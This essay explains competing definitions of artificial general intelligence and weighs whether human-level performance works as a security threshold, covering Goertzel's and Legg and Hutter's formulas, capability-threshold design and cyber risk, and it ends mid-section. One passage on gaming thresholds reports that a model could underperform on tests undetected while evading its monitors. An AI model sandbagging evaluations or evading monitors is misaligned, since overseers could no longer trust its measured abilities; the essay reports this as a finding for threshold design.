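# Defining artificial general intelligence, and whether human-level performance is a useful security threshold

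## What AGI and a security threshold are each for

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety policy. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that experts disagreed that month about whether Astra was an artificial general intelligence.

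Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can achieve a wide range of goals in varied settings. Researchers disagree about whether such a system must match people, and at what, but most of their definitions use human performance as the standard. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, writes in its short survey *AGI* that the term commonly refers to a hypothetical system that equals or exceeds people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks. A security threshold is a level, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government must act.

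The ideas of AGI and a security threshold developed separately. OpenAI's policy did not require the company to decide whether Astra was AGI before classifying it. Anyone who uses AGI as a security threshold, treating the arrival of human-level AI as the moment when AI becomes a near-term threat, needs an argument for doing so.

### Narrow and general AI

A chess program is narrow AI because it can do only one kind of task. A general system can take on tasks that its makers did not specifically prepare it for. Breadth is separate from skill. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which beats any person at arithmetic but is useless for everything else. The first large language models, programs that learn by predicting the next word of a text, wrote badly but could attempt many kinds of tasks.

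Researchers use benchmarks to measure and compare the skill of different systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. To compare a system with people, researchers also need a human baseline, which is the measured results of particular people on the same tasks. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, is a benchmark that places the player in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the benchmark's organizers found that Astra used fewer actions than their median human baseline on 96% of the levels.

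That result is informative, but it compares performance only with middling participants, not experts or hackers, and only on economy of moves in one family of puzzles. "Human-level performance" has a definite meaning only when someone specifies the people, tasks and conditions.

### Two origins of the term

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war, Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). The paper focuses mainly on molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble products from molecules and copy themselves. Gubrud argued that if two hostile states had factories that could double in number within hours, each would feel pressure to start building weapons before the other did. In Gubrud's view, advanced AI might separately create the same instability, even if molecular manufacturing never worked.

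Gubrud's definition of "advanced artificial general intelligence" has three parts:

- The systems "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed."
- They can acquire general knowledge, manipulate it and reason with it.
- They are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" for which people would otherwise have to supply the intelligence.

Gubrud's criterion was whether a machine could take a person's place in running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analyzing intelligence or planning a battle. The machine did not have to resemble a brain, be conscious or have any competence that its application did not strictly require.

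Substitution mattered to Gubrud because people had held back past arms races. In Gubrud's account, human labor set the scale of military production and limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War. People get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse. A machine that did the same work would not need a twenty-year education, and its owners could make as many copies as manufacturing capacity allowed. Eventually a state would have a war machine that it could order into action "without delay or resistance."

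This argument is speculative, written as a draft for a conference talk, and it offers no way to measure when a system meets the definition. The definition also sets a very high bar. A machine that replaced people in a single military activity would fall well short of "essentially any phase," yet it would remove the human limit on that activity. By Gubrud's reasoning, some of the danger should therefore come before AGI.

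The second origin was in AI research and had nothing to do with weapons. In the *Introduction* to a 2012 collection on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel write that the field began in the middle of the twentieth century with the aim of building thinking machines. Ambitious projects fell short of that aim, including the General Problem Solver, an early program meant to reason about many kinds of problems. Most researchers then turned to specific problems and single mental functions. Some welcomed the change as a gain in rigor, but Wang and Goertzel thought it had made the field lose sight of its original goal.

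Around 2002 Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who wanted to return to that goal, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin and needed a title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, a blog post of August 2011, that the working title was "Real AI," which seemed too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence." The name echoed the "g factor," the general mental ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. It also avoided "strong AI," which philosophers already used in arguments about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel did not love the new name. He conceded that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

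A research community formed around the term AGI, with a workshop of around 40 people in 2006, annual conferences from 2008 and a journal from 2009 (Wang 2007, *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that is still updated). The participants did not agree on a definition, but they shared the view that intelligence is one many-sided capacity and that researchers should study it as a whole.

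Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" to ask when machines would remove the human limits on making war, while Goertzel, Legg and their colleagues used it to ask what a mind with general abilities is and how to build one. A system could be relevant to one question but not the other. One that could run factories and plan battles would interest Gubrud even if it learned nothing outside its work. Wang and Goertzel count a system as general if it can apply its intelligence to various environments, even when its solutions are not correct or optimal, so a clumsy but versatile learner could qualify without threatening anyone.

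Neither camp thought that machines would stop at the human level. Gubrud expected AI to develop in unfamiliar forms, "bypassing human equivalence," and Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point." Gubrud's inquiry has continued under the newer name, for instance in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the research institute RAND's collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

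### Flaws, exploits and attacks

Cybersecurity is the area where AI developers have had to make these judgments about real models. In this field, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its maker did not intend, such as reading another customer's records. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw. Writing an exploit can take far more skill than spotting the flaw, and some flaws have no practical use to an attacker.

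A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, named for the zero days the maker has had to fix it. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can release a fix, called a patch, but anyone who has not installed the patch remains exposed. Attackers value zero-days because no patch exists. Defenders use the same skill to find them and close them first. OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find zero-days and write exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

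An exploit is still some way from a successful attack. An intruder usually has to get into a network, gain wider powers there, move to the machine that matters and then steal or damage something. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express this as a product:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the probability that one stage succeeds, given that all the earlier stages have succeeded. Suppose an attack has five stages and a competent intruder succeeds at each of them 80% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds about 33% of the time. If an AI system guarantees success at one stage without changing the others, the figure rises only to 41%. Superhuman ability at a single stage can therefore raise the overall chance of success only modestly.

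The product does not cover everything. At some stages, an attacker has alternatives, such as exploiting a software flaw or tricking an employee, and needs only one to work. AI can also let attackers make many more attempts, which raises the total harm even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

### What a threshold does

A threshold links a fact about a model to a duty. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes the usual form as an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, or the developer will delay the model. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which X is the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is an assurance that consumers cannot easily get such help from the model.

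Developers have two reasons to decide early which capabilities should trigger protections and what those protections should be. First, the protections can take a long time to build. Karnofsky's examples are securing a model against theft by determined outsiders with help from insiders, and making it reliably refuse dangerous requests, which developers did not know how to do when he wrote. Second, a company that waits until a model is ready for sale will decide under pressure from its rivals, and Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company sets weak triggers, others are pushed to match them. Under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, companies promised to name the levels of severe risk they would consider intolerable without adequate protections.

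A model can cross a capability threshold before it has caused any harm, and its developer may still be able to release it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats the threshold as a condition for going ahead. A developer may proceed if the model is below the threshold, or if it is above the threshold and the developer has put adequate safeguards in place. OpenAI released Astra on the second basis.

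### Four tests of a good threshold

A good threshold tracks harm, can be measured before the harm occurs, triggers a definite action, and is hard to game. Two lists of criteria together suggest these four tests. Karnofsky's list concerns dangerous capabilities, and the list in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) concerns any number that regulators use to identify risky models.

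A threshold tracks harm if the expected damage rises as models approach and cross it. Karnofsky requires a plausible account of how a capability would hurt people, and looks for threats with a real chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage. This excludes some harmful abilities, such as fraud, where a model might cause early losses but banks could improve their detection before the damage grew very large. He mostly considers abilities that some human experts already have, and asks what would happen if anyone could copy such an expert and run the copies at scale. This compares the model with a particular kind of expert and doesn't require it to have general intelligence.

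Benchmark scores give little indication of how much damage to expect unless someone checks them against events in the field. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety? (2026)* describes them as proxies of proxies, because researchers turn an abstract danger into a set of prompts and then turn the model's answers into a number. In its survey, 68% of the safety benchmarks relied on single exchanges with a model, which is not how people use these systems when safety is at stake.

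A security threshold must be measured early because its purpose is to warn people while they can still intervene. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) explains that measurement serves this purpose in safety engineering by signaling that a system is drifting toward harm. For example, on August 7, 2026, almost four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model.

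Early measurement becomes harder as models improve. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals," the hardest tests that anyone could practically run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause a catastrophe, but no practical test could show that, so Karnofsky argues that developers should act as if the danger were real.

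A definite action means that the people in charge know what they must do once a model crosses the threshold. For that, the commitment must specify what to do (the "then") and state precisely when to do it (the "if"). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but he gave no definition or test, as AGI Society pointed out. Without one, a regulator could not have based a duty on his statement.

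The last test is whether a threshold is hard to evade, since a developer with a product to sell has an interest in reading a vague threshold narrowly or choosing an easy test for it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence (2025)* usefully proposes checking whether several evaluators with the same resources reach the same verdict on the same model. This check is often impossible now because, as Anterola and colleagues observe, companies often rely on private tests that outsiders cannot verify.

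A model may also deliberately underperform on the test. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when the company was pushing it to evade its monitors. The finding doesn't show that Astra tends to do this, but it weakens any threshold that depends on a model performing at its full ability.

These tests conflict. The computing power used to train a model is easy to calculate, and the developer can estimate it before training begins. It is also hard to game, since cutting it generally makes the model less capable. But Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. Direct estimates of risk are closer to what a security planner wants to know, but they are much harder to make. Heim and Koessler propose using computing power as an early filter to pick out models for scrutiny, then using closer tests of capability to decide which safeguards a model needs.

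## Goertzel's definitions of general intelligence

In his 2006 book *The Hidden Pattern*, Ben Goertzel defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. He sometimes adds that the system must do this with limited computing resources. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, quotes this version in *What is AGI?* The definition does not refer to people, so an animal or a machine could satisfy it without thinking like a human.

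Goertzel and Pennachin gave a looser description of AGI in the preface to their 2007 book of that name. In their account, an AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and control over itself. It can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and it can learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. Goertzel's later formulas leave out self-understanding and measure only how well a system achieves its goals.

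### What "complex" means

Goertzel explains the word "complex" through what he calls the patternist philosophy of mind, which he reviews in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). According to this theory, a mind is the set of patterns in a system, plus the patterns that emerge between that system and other systems it interacts with. A thing is complex if it contains a rich variety of patterns.

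A pattern is a way of producing something that is simpler than the thing itself. In the older and plainer version of the theory, a pair (f, x) is a pattern in y if

f ∗ x = y and σ(f) + σ(x) < σ(y)

The sign ∗ stands for a way of combining two things, such as running a program f on data x. The function σ measures how much it takes to specify something, for example its length in characters. Suppose y is a table of 1,000 characters, and a 60-character program can rebuild it from 40 characters of data. Together the program and data come to 100 characters, so they are a pattern in the table. In a later version, Goertzel also adds in what it takes to combine the parts, and gives each pattern an intensity, which is the fraction by which this total is smaller than σ(y). If combining the parts adds nothing, the intensity here is (1,000 − 100) / 1,000, or 0.9.

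Something can therefore be hard to describe without being complex in Goertzel's sense. A long record of coin tosses is very hard to describe but contains almost no pattern, because it almost certainly has no shorter recipe. A million zeros in a row have one very strong pattern but little variety. A city or a large computer network is complex because many different regularities overlap in it.

This account makes the definition more precise, but it does not produce a score. Anyone comparing two systems still has to decide which goals and environments to include and how much each should count. Goertzel took the framework for doing this from Legg and Hutter.

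### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, worked with Marcus Hutter on a measure of intelligence that would apply to any system. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), they summarized what expert definitions of human intelligence had in common as the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

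In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent acts and an environment responds with observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the coins and their rules are the environment, and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter use rewards, as people do when they train dogs, because they cannot assume that every agent understands instructions.

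The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, written as a rule that gives the probability of each action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in light of the same history.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total cannot exceed 1.
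- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives. Each additional bit of description halves it.
- Σ means that the products are added up over every environment that fits the reward limit and whose probabilities a computer could in principle calculate.

The weights are needed because there are infinitely many environments, which cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter favor simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more elaborate formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. The weights fall steeply as descriptions get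 longer, from 1/1,024 for an environment with a 10-bit description to about one in a million for one with a 20-bit description.

Legg and Hutter check the formula against some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores very low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, also scores very low, because chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher than Deep Blue, since it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. An agent that also plans two steps ahead scores higher still, because it will give up a small reward now for a larger one on the next turn.

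A program that could only break into computers would score about as low as Deep Blue because it is narrow. That score would be correct for a measure of generality, but the program could still threaten a network, so a security planner could not use the formula to identify dangerous programs.

Nobody knows how people would score on this scale. Legg and Hutter expect a person to do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialized for handling information from human senses. They suggest that a person might not score very high compared with some learning programs, and say that only experiments could settle this.

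### Goertzel's 2010 changes

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, wanted a measure closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which combine some generality with some specialization. He made the weights adjustable and separated goals from environments. The result is what he calls pragmatic general intelligence:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) τ(g, μ, |T|) V(π, μ, g, T)

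The sum runs over environments μ, goals g and time intervals T. The weight ν(μ) replaces 2^(−K(μ)) and can be any probability distribution over environments. The weight γ(g, μ) is how much goal g matters in environment μ. Making coffee, for example, can have a high weight in a kitchen and zero weight in a data center. The term τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over an interval of length |T|, and 0 otherwise. For example, ten minutes is long enough to judge whether an agent can make a pot of coffee, but not whether it can earn a university degree. V is the reward the agent can expect while pursuing the goal during the interval.

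Goertzel says that ν and γ now gauge complexity in this formula, where "complex" no longer refers directly to patterns. Whoever chooses these weights therefore decides which goals and environments count as complex enough to matter.

His second measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, takes account of cost:

Π_Eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) τ(g, μ, |T|) [η(μ, g, T, Q) / Q] V(π, μ, g, T)

Q is the amount of computing resources the agent uses, with time, memory and energy combined into one number. η is the probability that the agent uses that amount, which can vary between attempts. The sum now also runs over possible values of Q. An agent that achieves the same results as another with half the resources scores twice as high.

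Legg and Hutter had already rejected this kind of adjustment as "either superfluous, or wrong." They argued that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition need not mention them. They added that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also pointed out that a rat with human learning ability would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Goertzel thinks limited resources shape how real minds work. In his view, a mind with limited resources needs several kinds of memory and learning that help one another when one gets stuck, which he calls cognitive synergy.

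Dividing by Q, the amount of computing an agent uses, can rank a weak agent above a much more capable one. An agent that earns 0.9 with ten units of computing scores 0.09, while one that earns 0.1 with half a unit scores 0.2. Goertzel mentions treating resource use as a separate objective instead. That would suit a security planner better, because cost and ability matter for different threats. A government may be willing to pay for an expensive system that can break into a well-defended target, while a cheap system of modest ability could let many more people attack weaker ones.

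The third measure is breadth. Goertzel calls each combination of environment, goal and interval a context. For each context, he calculates the agent's expected reward per unit of resources:

χ(μ, g, T) = Σ η(μ, g, T, Q) V(π, μ, g, T) / Q

Goertzel multiplies each χ by the weights ν, γ and τ, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. These shares, written χᴾ, show how the agent's weighted success is distributed among contexts. Intellectual breadth is their entropy, H(χᴾ) = −Σ χᴾ log χᴾ, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. It is zero if all of an agent's success comes from one context, as with a chess program, and rises as success spreads over more contexts.

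Goertzel presented the 2010 measure of generality as a rigorous way to distinguish general AI from narrow AI. But the measure uses entropy, which gives a continuous scale, so someone still has to choose the point at which a system counts as general.

### Two agents and two sets of weights

An agent's measured intelligence can depend heavily on the weights, as a small example shows. Only three goals matter in this example: answering customers' questions, keeping accounts and finding flaws in software. Agent A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on them, and Agent B scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. Each goal has one environment and one suitable interval, and each attempt uses one unit of resources.

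An office manager might choose weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Agent A then scores

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and agent B scores 0.58. A security team might prefer weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, which give A 0.34 and B 0.78. The table adds each agent's breadth, using logarithms to base 2. The highest possible breadth with three goals is about 1.58.

| Weights | A's score | B's score | A's breadth | B's breadth |
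|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 1.11 | 1.55 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.46 | 0.88 |

The agents are the same in both rows, but their rankings on intelligence and breadth both reverse. B is the broader agent under the office manager's weights but the narrower one under the security team's, because the security team's weights make most of B's success come from a single goal.

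Breadth also needs to be read alongside the score, because an agent can have high breadth while being equally bad at everything. An agent that scored only 0.1 on all three goals would have a breadth of 1.49 under the office manager's weights, well above A's.

B's score of 0.9 at finding flaws matters most for security, but B's total under the office manager's weights is only 0.58. A threshold of 0.7 on that total would flag A and miss B. The security team's weights would flag B, but a total weighted that way mostly measures one dangerous ability rather than general intelligence.

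### Objections and replies

The best-known problem with universal intelligence is that nobody can calculate it. The weights in Υ depend on the Kolmogorov complexity of each environment, and no program can compute that for every environment. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical design for the agent that would score highest, is also uncomputable. A limited version, AIXItl, searches through every program up to a certain length and running time before each action. A computer could run it in principle, but Goertzel calls it completely infeasible in practice.

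Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test have different jobs. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities at all, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would rather keep the clean definition and look for better approximations, for instance by trying an agent in a large sample of simulated environments. An earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo, the C-Test, shows that approximation can work. It replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that includes running time, and asks people to complete letter sequences such as a, d, g, j. (The answer is m.)

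Goertzel's formulas avoid the problem in another way, since a user can choose weights that are easy to calculate. His 2010 paper also describes how to estimate the measures by observing a real system in a real environment. This makes the formulas more usable, but the quality of an estimate is limited by the quality of the sample of goals and environments. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014) observe in *A Formal Model of Intelligent Agents* that very general models such as Hutter's have yielded few specific lessons for engineers.

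The other main difficulty is that the adjustable weights look arbitrary. Legg and Hutter had tried hard to avoid any such choice. They rejected the usual method of discounting future rewards because it needs a discount rate, and they wanted one definition of intelligence, "not a range of definitions." But their definition still depends on a reference machine, the idealized computer that runs the programs. Changing that machine can change the length of the shortest program, and therefore which of two agents ranks higher. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and acknowledged that nobody had found an elegant solution.

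Goertzel accepts that the weights depend on circumstances. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), he proposes weighting goals and environments by how easily a community of agents with bodies could communicate them to one another. He intended this to avoid both "excessive mathematical generality" and excessive anthropomorphism. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe argue more broadly that any real intelligence with limited resources will have structures that reflect the tasks and environments in which it arose. If they are right, perfectly neutral weights would not describe any mind that could exist.

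That is a reasonable defense of the formula as a theory of minds, but it helps much less with choosing a security threshold. There is no obvious reason why goals that are easy to communicate between embodied agents would also cause the most damage. A planner would do better to weight goals explicitly by expected harm, which would measure dangerous capability and depend little on generality.

Goertzel does not think that any single number captures intelligence. In his 2021 review he calls intelligence open-ended and treats achieving goals as only one aspect of it. He proposes joy, growth and choice as other aspects and defines them in terms of patterns. Joy, for example, is patterns persisting over time, and growth is new patterns appearing. He adds that nobody yet understands well how these qualities relate to breadth, efficiency and success at goals.

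### Where human level enters

None of these formulas contains a term for human ability. To call a system "human-level" in Goertzel's terms, someone would have to choose both the weights and the people to compare it with.

Goertzel did use human comparisons when he turned from theory to practical goals. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel et al., 2012), he and eleven co-authors set out a route to AGI that grew out of a 2009 workshop. Their goal was a system with the broad range of general intelligence found in people, and they concluded that measuring it comprehensively and in fine detail was "practically impossible," partly because human intelligence is so varied. A person may be much better at some things than others, and two people with similar overall performance may have quite different strengths.

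They proposed milestones rather than a fine scale. The milestones followed the stages of child development, from an infant grasping and searching for hidden objects to an adolescent reasoning about hypothetical events. This gave researchers with very different designs a common way to describe progress, but the milestones have not been a good guide to the order in which machines acquire abilities. Language models, for example, learned to write programs and do mathematics without first learning to grasp or crawl.

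Goertzel also proposed tests for recognizing AGI, two of which became well known. In the coffee test, a robot has to enter an average American home and work out how to make coffee. It must find the machine, the coffee and whatever else it needs, and learn what the buttons do. The idea came from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who predicted in 2007 that nobody would build a robot that could do this in an unfamiliar house. In the robot college student test, a robot has to enroll at a university, take classes as human students do and earn a degree. MIRI judged that the student test was probably harder.

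Both tests have the advantage of an easily recognized result, but they require abilities that have little to do with most security threats. A program without a body cannot make coffee, however good it is at writing exploits. Earning a degree requires a much wider range of abilities, but a system could become a capable hacker long before it could graduate in a subject like history.

Engineers might also pass a test without building the ability it was meant to reveal. MIRI gives the example of self-driving cars, which a researcher in the 1960s might have thought would need general intelligence. Google made the problem easier by mapping almost every road in advance. A company that wanted to pass the coffee test could similarly study American kitchens in advance.

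In his 2014 survey, *Artificial General Intelligence: Concept, State of the Art, and Future Prospects*, Goertzel concluded that it may be relatively straightforward to test whether a system has reached human level. His examples were the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, and a robot graduating from school or university. He wrote that measures of partial progress were "more controversial and problematic."

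The example of the two agents suggests why. If A's score on the third goal rose from 0.1 to 0.95, A would be better than B at every goal and would rank higher under any weights. Likewise, people can recognize a system that matches humans at every goal without agreeing on the weights. Before that point, a system is better than people at some goals and worse at others, so how it ranks against them depends on the weights.

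This is a serious problem for using AGI as an early warning, because the warning would probably have to come while the system's abilities are still uneven. By Goertzel's account, that is when general intelligence is hardest to measure.

In *A cognitive API and its application to AGI intelligence assessment*, Goertzel and Yu (2014) proposed a standard set of queries covering the main aspects of human-like intelligence, and a rating called the APIQ for how well a system handles them. The APIQ was qualitative, though they thought it could in principle be made numerical. It was one of many proposals, and as AGI Society noted in September 2026, there is still no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

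Even the tests for whether AGI has been achieved have proved less settled than Goertzel's survey suggested. He later discussed language models on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show. According to a TubeGraph summary, he said that the Turing test had never been a strong measure of general intelligence because people are easy to fool. AI systems were by then getting close to passing it, but he did not consider them AGI.

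### Goertzel on current models

Goertzel does not think language models will become human-level AGI by themselves. According to TubeGraph, he said in the same conversation that the current type of model could do many remarkable things and be a valuable part of an AGI. His own design, OpenCog Hyperon, is instead built around a large network of linked knowledge that several kinds of reasoning and learning can share.

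He nonetheless expects AGI soon. He told Koetsier, in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, that "we're pretty close" but "we're not there yet." The listing for *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*, a debate with the podcaster, gives 2029 as his date for AGI.

In September 2026, Goertzel told Musser that he had been using GPT-6 Astra. He found that it did nothing he could not do himself, although it worked faster and let him get more done. He also thought it lacked a creative spark.

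This is one expert's judgment about his own work, and he did not apply his formulas to reach it. Astra's speed would raise its score somewhat on his efficient measure, which counts time as a resource. Speed also matters to a defender, whether or not the system is creative.

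## Definitions that use people as the yardstick

Goertzel's formulas leave open which goals count and which people, if any, to compare a system with. The definitions that companies and researchers argue over in public answer both questions, but in different ways. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts them by what each one counts as the achievement. Two definitions that both say "human-level" can belong to different families if one measures the work a system produces and the other measures how efficiently it learns. Four families account for most of the argument:

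| Family | What counts as the achievement | People in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Doing better than a stated share of people at a wide range of tasks | Mostly skilled adults |
| Economic output | Doing most paid work, or earning a stated profit | Workers in each occupation, or nobody |
| Learning efficiency | Picking up unfamiliar tasks with little practice | People who are new to the same tasks |
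| Cognitive profile | Matching people at every mental ability on a list | A well-educated adult |

### Task performance

The best-known definition of this kind is in Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), which proposes a scale modeled on the levels of autonomous driving. The scale rates performance and generality separately, and it is based only on what a system can do, not how it does it.

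The scale has five levels of performance. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and a Virtuoso one the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. According to METR, the framework put ChatGPT and Gemini at Emerging, because they could attempt many kinds of tasks but fell below the median skilled person in most areas.

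The comparison group changes between the first level and the second. If the task is drafting a contract, an unskilled person is someone who has never done it, while the skilled adults are presumably lawyers. Percentiles also rank ability without measuring its amount. The gap between the 50th and the 90th percentile could be small in spelling and large in finding software flaws, so the same step up the scale could mean very different changes in danger.

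Looser versions of this definition count a system as AGI if it beats people at "most" cognitive tasks, without listing the tasks. Aguilera Briones puts these in a separate family because whoever claims a system is AGI can also choose the tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he tested whether several definitions support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The loose performance definition supported the claim, the Levels of AGI, cognitive profile and learning definitions did not, and the result for the economic definition was unclear. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so the exercise only illustrates how they disagree.

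Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which lists ten mental faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks, instructions and tools to an AI system and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a US high school education. The system would get a percentile for each faculty, so this framework belongs with the cognitive profiles.

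Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample, but this understates how few people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be larger, but still well below half. A system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would have a profile that hardly any person has.

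The paper illustrates the method with three hypothetical systems and does not score any real model. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to build new tests. The framework leaves out what a system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. Burnell and colleagues say that cognitive tests cannot replace testing a system in the setting where people will use it.

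### Economic output

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." It compares these systems with the people who now do each job. Aguilera Briones notes that the definition leaves a lot unsettled, including where one occupation ends and another begins, what quality of work is good enough, how much supervision the system may have, and what it may cost. It is also hard to show that a system could do most jobs before anyone has put it to work in them.

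Critics have judged OpenAI's claims by its own definitions. After OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had brought in "the AGI era," Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that the claims about the model had serious flaws under the company's own definitions.

A second economic criterion uses profit instead of human performance. According to December 2024 press reports cited by METR, Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that generates $100 billion in profits. Such a figure suits a contract because accountants can check it. But in *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object that narrow technologies can also make a lot of money, citing the iPhone, which has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

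Profit would make a particularly poor security threshold. It depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product, and it comes after the capability. If a developer withheld a system from sale because it was too dangerous, the system would earn nothing and never meet the threshold.

### Efficiency of learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it, according to Aguilera Briones. He rejects performance as the measure. His reason, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, is that a developer can give a system skill by using enough training data, so a high score need not reflect any general ability to reason.

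Suppose two players reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. A performance test would rank them equally, but the first player is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, at least at learning chess.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks use puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set that people find easy, according to Aguilera Briones. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, also tests exploration and planning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on that version, depending on the test setup, as Buntz reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026).

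Efficient learning would help an intruder facing an unfamiliar network. But a system that needed millions of examples to learn how to break into computers could do just as much damage once it had the skill.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

Hendrycks and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to turn "human-level" into a number. Their group of 33 includes AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in human intelligence testing. By their definition, an AGI must at least equal a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency," meaning both the breadth and the depth of its abilities.

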